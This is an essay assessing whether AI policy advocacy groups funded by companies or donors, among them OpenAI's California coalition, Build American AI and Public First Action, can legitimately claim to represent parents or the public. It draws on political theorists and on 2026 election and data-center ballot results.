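Lessig objects to some groups' influence but not others'. His test is whether anyone who wanted to could join the group that politicians depend on. He compares a large union that gets its members to vote for candidates who score at least 90% on its scorecard with a business association that gives money to candidates who score at least 90% on its own. A politician might chase both scores in the same way, but every adult citizen has a vote to offer, and most could never afford to become an important funder.

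His essay is about Congress, though the University of Chicago Magazine reports that he has since extended the idea of institutional corruption to finance, the media and universities. Applying it to nonprofits takes more care, because no constitution specifies whom they should depend on. A trade association may properly depend on the companies that pay its dues. The conflict arises when a group says it speaks for parents or the public, because it then ought to depend on them as well. Lesterland is a fairly good analogy for that situation. Any parent can join Build American AI's mailing list, but hardly any could give enough money for the group to notice if they stopped.

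Dennis Thompson, the political theorist whose work Lessig builds on, replies that improper dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of corruption. A politician who doesn't need a lobbyist's money may still listen to him because they travel together. The California case supports Thompson, since Common Sense Media didn't depend on OpenAI's money but still gave up a stricter ballot measure when it made its agreement with OpenAI.

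Unions don't fully pass Lessig's test either. The union in his example offers votes, but the American Federation of Teachers gave money to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC. That money came from dues that ordinary teachers can afford, so it is closer to votes than a billionaire's gift would be.

### Donors who mean well

Lessig worries about funders whose interests conflict with the public's, but many donors to AI groups, in both camps, believe they are helping everyone. Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich argue in *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle* that good intentions aren't enough. The principle is that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Theorists usually apply it to governments, but Saunders-Hastings and Reich also apply it to philanthropy.

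Their main example is an HIV/AIDS program that the Gates Foundation started in Botswana in 2000. By 2005, AIDS deaths had fallen significantly, but child mortality and pregnancy-related deaths had risen. Critics suspected that the program's higher salaries had drawn doctors away from ordinary care, and complained that it had shut elected officials out of decisions. The director of a partner fund admitted that such programs may have had a "distorting effect," but said that paying for local health care wasn't the fund's job.

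Saunders-Hastings and Reich think the foundation's work probably does far more good than harm, but they object to how it makes decisions. A company that raises its prices doesn't usually claim to do so for its customers' benefit, but someone who claims to act for other people's benefit and gives them no say is treating them as poor judges of their own interests. They compare this to rich parents offering their grown children money in stages, with conditions on how to spend it. The children are better off and have freely agreed, but the parents have still insulted them.

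A group funded by AI safety donors can't fully answer its critics by saying that its donors have nothing to gain. Saunders-Hastings argued in *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018) that the influence of the rich can be undemocratic even when they are public-spirited. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's California coalition. OpenAI has ordinary commercial reasons to lobby, but once it campaigned in the name of parents and children, it owed them more than a company owes the public when it lobbies for itself.

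The argument is weaker for policy groups than for health programs. The Gates Foundation's money directly affected which patients saw a doctor, while a think tank that proposes a law still has to persuade legislators, whom voters can remove. Saunders-Hastings and Reich accept that donors would have more freedom if everyone had equal influence over government. They think influence is unequal now, partly because of spending by large donors.

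They don't want governments to forbid such grants. They say it would be outrageous for the United States to block the foundation's money when Botswana's elected officials had accepted its terms. They prefer grants without conditions, community members on foundations' boards and public records of what foundations have paid for.

### Power without a claim to represent

Rubenstein doubts that representation is the right test at all. She discusses a section of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law, that made companies report whether their minerals came from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped fund conflict there. The advocacy groups Enough Project and Global Witness helped write the section. Its critics say mining companies then left the area and tens of thousands of Congolese miners lost their work, though the Enough Project disputes this.

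The two groups could answer the natural criticism, that they represented the miners badly, by saying that they never claimed to represent anyone and were only offering expert opinion. Rubenstein thinks this answer is hard to refute. Scholars don't agree on when representation takes place. If it depends on what a group says about itself, a group can escape criticism by denying that it represents anyone, whereas a test based on what the audience believes gives the group no say in the standard others use to judge it.

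She would ask instead whether a group misuses its power. She describes four ways it can. It can seriously harm the basic interests of poor or marginalized people. It can displace those people or someone with a better claim to represent them. It can build up the ability to interfere in those people's lives without having to consider their views. And it can take advantage of a weaker partner's lack of money by offering terms that the partner would refuse in fairer circumstances.

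Displacement is the most useful of these ideas for AI politics. If a committee has one seat for a witness representing parents and gives it to OpenAI's coalition, an independent parents' group doesn't get to speak. The coalition could displace that group without saying anything false. A think tank that says only that it works "in the public interest" can displace other groups too, even though it avoids most questions about whom it represents. Displacement can also happen when a group is right. The World Bank kept calling the report on Ghana "the Oxfam report," which annoyed the Ghanaian groups that had also commissioned it.

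But Rubenstein wrote about aid organizations, and in a survey she cites, fewer than 10% of those examined claimed to speak for people or groups in poor countries. Many AI groups publicly claim to speak for people. Build American AI counts its "grassroots advocates," so it is fair to ask whether it represents them. Rubenstein's test also needs some idea of representation, because judging whether a group has displaced a more legitimate representative requires deciding what makes one legitimate.

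### The case for patrons

Another view is that every cause needs patrons, so funding proves nothing by itself. Walker's survey gives this some support, since most of the American citizen groups in it had started with outside money. Reich calls foundations plutocratic but also sees two democratic benefits in them, according to Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*. They can pay for public goods that governments neglect, and they can try long experiments because nobody can vote them out. Redwood Research, for example, might not exist if its donors had waited for public demand.

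Some people also think critics exaggerate how free donors are. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* argues that calling foundations "unaccountable" is too formalistic, since even unelected federal judges respond informally to public opinion. Greg Brockman, for example, responded to informal pressure when he stopped giving to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected. But that pressure came from his colleagues, who have much more influence over him than the average voter does.

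Defenders of patrons are right that outside money alone doesn't discredit a group. But their reasons for the group to exist don't establish whom it speaks for. A foundation can pay to start a parents' organization, but the organization can't bargain for parents until they are able to control it.

### Six questions to ask a funded group

Each of these views identifies something worth checking:

- What does the funder stand to gain if the group succeeds?
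- How much of the group's budget comes from that funder?
- How much control does the funder have over what the group says and does?
- Does the group hide its funder from the people it recruits or tries to persuade?
- Has the group ever opposed its funder on something important?
- Can the people it speaks for reject its claim or remove its leaders?

A funder with a large stake has a reason to misuse a group, but as Saunders-Hastings and Reich show, one with no stake may still leave people out. The funder's share of the budget is a rough measure of dependence in Lessig's sense. It can overstate the power of a donor who gave all the money years ago, and understate the power of a small donor who has influence with other donors. *Co-opting Nonprofits*, in Boston Review, found that nonprofits complain about foundations but almost never criticize them directly, partly for fear of scaring off other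 foundations. A group with ten donors may therefore have less freedom than it seems to, if the donors all know each other.

A funder's control over a group is easiest to judge from the terms of its grants. A foundation that pays for one narrow project after another is treating the group as a subcontractor. A group's opposition to its funder is good evidence of independence if the issue mattered to the funder and the group had something to lose. If a group funded by OpenAI put out a press release mildly disagreeing with the company about a minor bill, that would be weak evidence.

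Combining the answers into a score would be a mistake, because five of the questions are about the funder and only the last is about the people the group speaks for. A group could have a generous, open donor with nothing to gain and still represent nobody. Hiding the funder can by itself defeat a claim to represent people, since those who don't know whom they are joining haven't authorized the group in any useful sense.

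When a group discloses its funding, readers can test its claim to represent people by asking whether it could continue without its main funder, and whether it would have to change if most of the people it speaks for left. If only the funder's departure would matter, the group may be useful and sincere, but its funding defeats its claim to represent those people.

### Five groups compared

Here, the foundation-funded policy group is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and the dues-funded union is the American Federation of Teachers. "Unknown" means no public evidence seems to settle the question.

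| | Build American AI | California coalition | Public First Action | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | American Federation of Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's stake | Large, if its donors resemble Leading the Future's | Large | Large for Anthropic, unknown for most others | Indirect, through its funders' Anthropic stake | Members' own jobs |
| Largest funder's share | Unknown | All of it | At most 25% in June, perhaps 40% by November | Unknown | Small, as dues pay for most of its work |
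| Funder's control | Unknown, though it is an offshoot of Leading the Future | High, as OpenAI's lawyers started it | Anthropic ruled out election spending, the rest unknown | Unknown | Officers answer to members |
| Concealment | Most donors secret, parent group public | Emails to recruits left out OpenAI | Most donors secret, Anthropic's gifts public | Largest known grant public | AI companies' gift public |
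| Opposed its funder | No known case | No known case | No known case | Unknown | Partly |
| Can people reject or remove it? | They can unsubscribe | Member groups can quit, but parents can't | No known way | No known way | Members can usually vote |

The California coalition has the weakest claim to represent people, because OpenAI paid for all of it and hid its role from recruits. Two member groups quit over this, but the parents the coalition was named after could not. Age checks for chatbots may still be a good idea, and a legislator can consider the arguments for them without accepting that the coalition spoke for parents.

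Build American AI and Public First Action both have large secret donors, and neither seems to give the public a way to change its policies. Public First Action's biggest known donor has at least been named publicly, and more than half of the group's money seems to come from other donors. But having several large donors instead of one doesn't make a group answerable to the public. Build American AI has more to prove because it makes the more specific claim that half a million people are its advocates.

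Missing answers should count against a group's claim to represent people, because the group has the information and is asking for special treatment, but they aren't evidence of wrongdoing. Either group could supply most of them without identifying anyone. For example, it could publish that its largest donor provides 35% of its budget, works in the AI industry and has no seat on the board.

The public also has no known way to remove the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, but this matters less if the institute offers analysis and doesn't claim to speak for anyone. Legislators can check its reasoning, though they should still ask whom it might crowd out, since a committee that fills a hearing with think tanks has less time to hear from the workers those think tanks write about.

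The teachers' union has the strongest claim of the five, and it has shown some independence from companies that give it money. OpenAI helps pay for its AI training academy, yet the union has funded the Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against candidates whom Leading the Future supports. The entry in the table is "partly" because the money Brockman gives Leading the Future isn't OpenAI's. The union also speaks only for its members, who may want different things than parents or students do. Few members are likely to choose their officers mainly over AI, so voting gives them only rough control over what the union says about it.

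### What the 2026 results show about public opinion

Groups that fail these tests often appeal to public opinion instead, but a poll about feelings toward AI doesn't show legislators which policy people want. Supporters may argue that a group's funding doesn't matter if most people agree with the group. Safety-backed groups can make this argument more easily than industry-backed ones. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, 26% of voters have positive feelings about AI, 46% have negative ones, and only 10% of Americans are more excited than concerned about it. But a person who dislikes AI might want a strict federal law, separate state laws or just fewer chatbots in schools.

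In November, communities in ten states voted on 41 local data center measures, and 40 of the results went against data centers, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut and three other Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Piqua and others banned them completely.

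These places weren't a random sample, since communities are more likely to hold such a vote after a local dispute. But a result of 40 to 1 would be very surprising if people were evenly divided. An October poll by Bowling Green State University also found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers. Build American AI, which had announced a campaign for data centers in Ohio, doesn't seem to speak for most people there, at least on this subject.

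The votes on data centers don't show that Public First Action speaks for the public. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters worried about energy bills, land use and local control. Someone in Piqua can vote to keep out a noisy data center without having any opinion on safety tests for advanced AI. Some of the measures weren't limited to data centers. One in Wisconsin requires voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million, which could include a factory.

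The elections for Congress are even harder to interpret. Leading the Future's network spent money on three competitive races in the general election and lost all three. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that its largest effort was for Darline Graham, on whose race two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline," so voters heard about AI's effects from at least one side. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts the two industries together and finds that they backed the loser in nine of the first 12 competitive races called. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

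But Democrats also gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the losers were Republicans. Gage lists nine candidates the Public First network supported in the general election. All four Democrats won, and four of the five Republicans lost. If voters had cared more about AI safety than about party, those Republicans should have done better. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz won with support from Leading the Future, while the Republican Public First supported lost. Someone who looked only at that race might conclude that voters wanted weaker AI rules.

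Gage also credits the committees she calls AI populists with defeating all 11 of their targets. Both committees targeted Senator Jon Husted, so the 11 targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans in a bad year for their party. Only the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, is hard to attribute to the swing against Republicans. A better test, which nobody seems to have published yet, would compare each candidate with others from the same party in similar districts whom the AI committees did not target.

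In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. This suggests the subject mattered to them, but the figure doesn't separate AI from data centers or show which policies these voters wanted.

### Agreeing with people and answering to them

Suppose better polls showed that 70% of Americans agreed with everything Public First Action wants today. That would be a good argument for its policies, but it wouldn't make the group the public's representative.

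Legislators would need a representative for questions the polls don't cover. The Ohioans who want a temporary ban on data centers haven't said whether it should last six months or five years, or what the state should accept in return for ending it. A group claiming to represent them could settle many such details to suit its funder. If voters like safety audits, stricter liability and limits on data centers equally, a group funded by an AI company could campaign only for audits, which might cost the company least. All of its positions would be popular, but the public would have no influence over which ones it chose.

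People can also change their minds. If Americans came to like data centers next year, a group that answered to them would have to reconsider its position, while a group that merely happened to agree with them could carry on as before. An election can have little effect on a group with its own money. Voters rejected many of the candidates that the Leading the Future and Public First networks supported, but they had no way to remove the networks themselves. Leading the Future ended the campaign with money left over and said it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort." Public First also plans to continue, although most of the Republicans it supported lost.

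A group can also answer to people without agreeing with the majority. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* notes that unions have defended data centers. A construction union's support for a project in Ohio may be unpopular, but if its members want the jobs, it is representing them properly. A group that speaks for a small minority may have to oppose public opinion constantly. It only needs to stay close to its own constituency. If it keeps taking positions those people reject, its claim to represent them fails, no matter who funds the group.

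Groups with rich funders could become more accountable without giving up the money. Build American AI could ask its half a million supporters whether Congress should cancel state AI laws even if the federal law that replaces them is weaker. Public First Action could recruit members and let them elect part of its board. These votes would matter only if the groups published the results and agreed in advance to follow them, even when a large donor objects.
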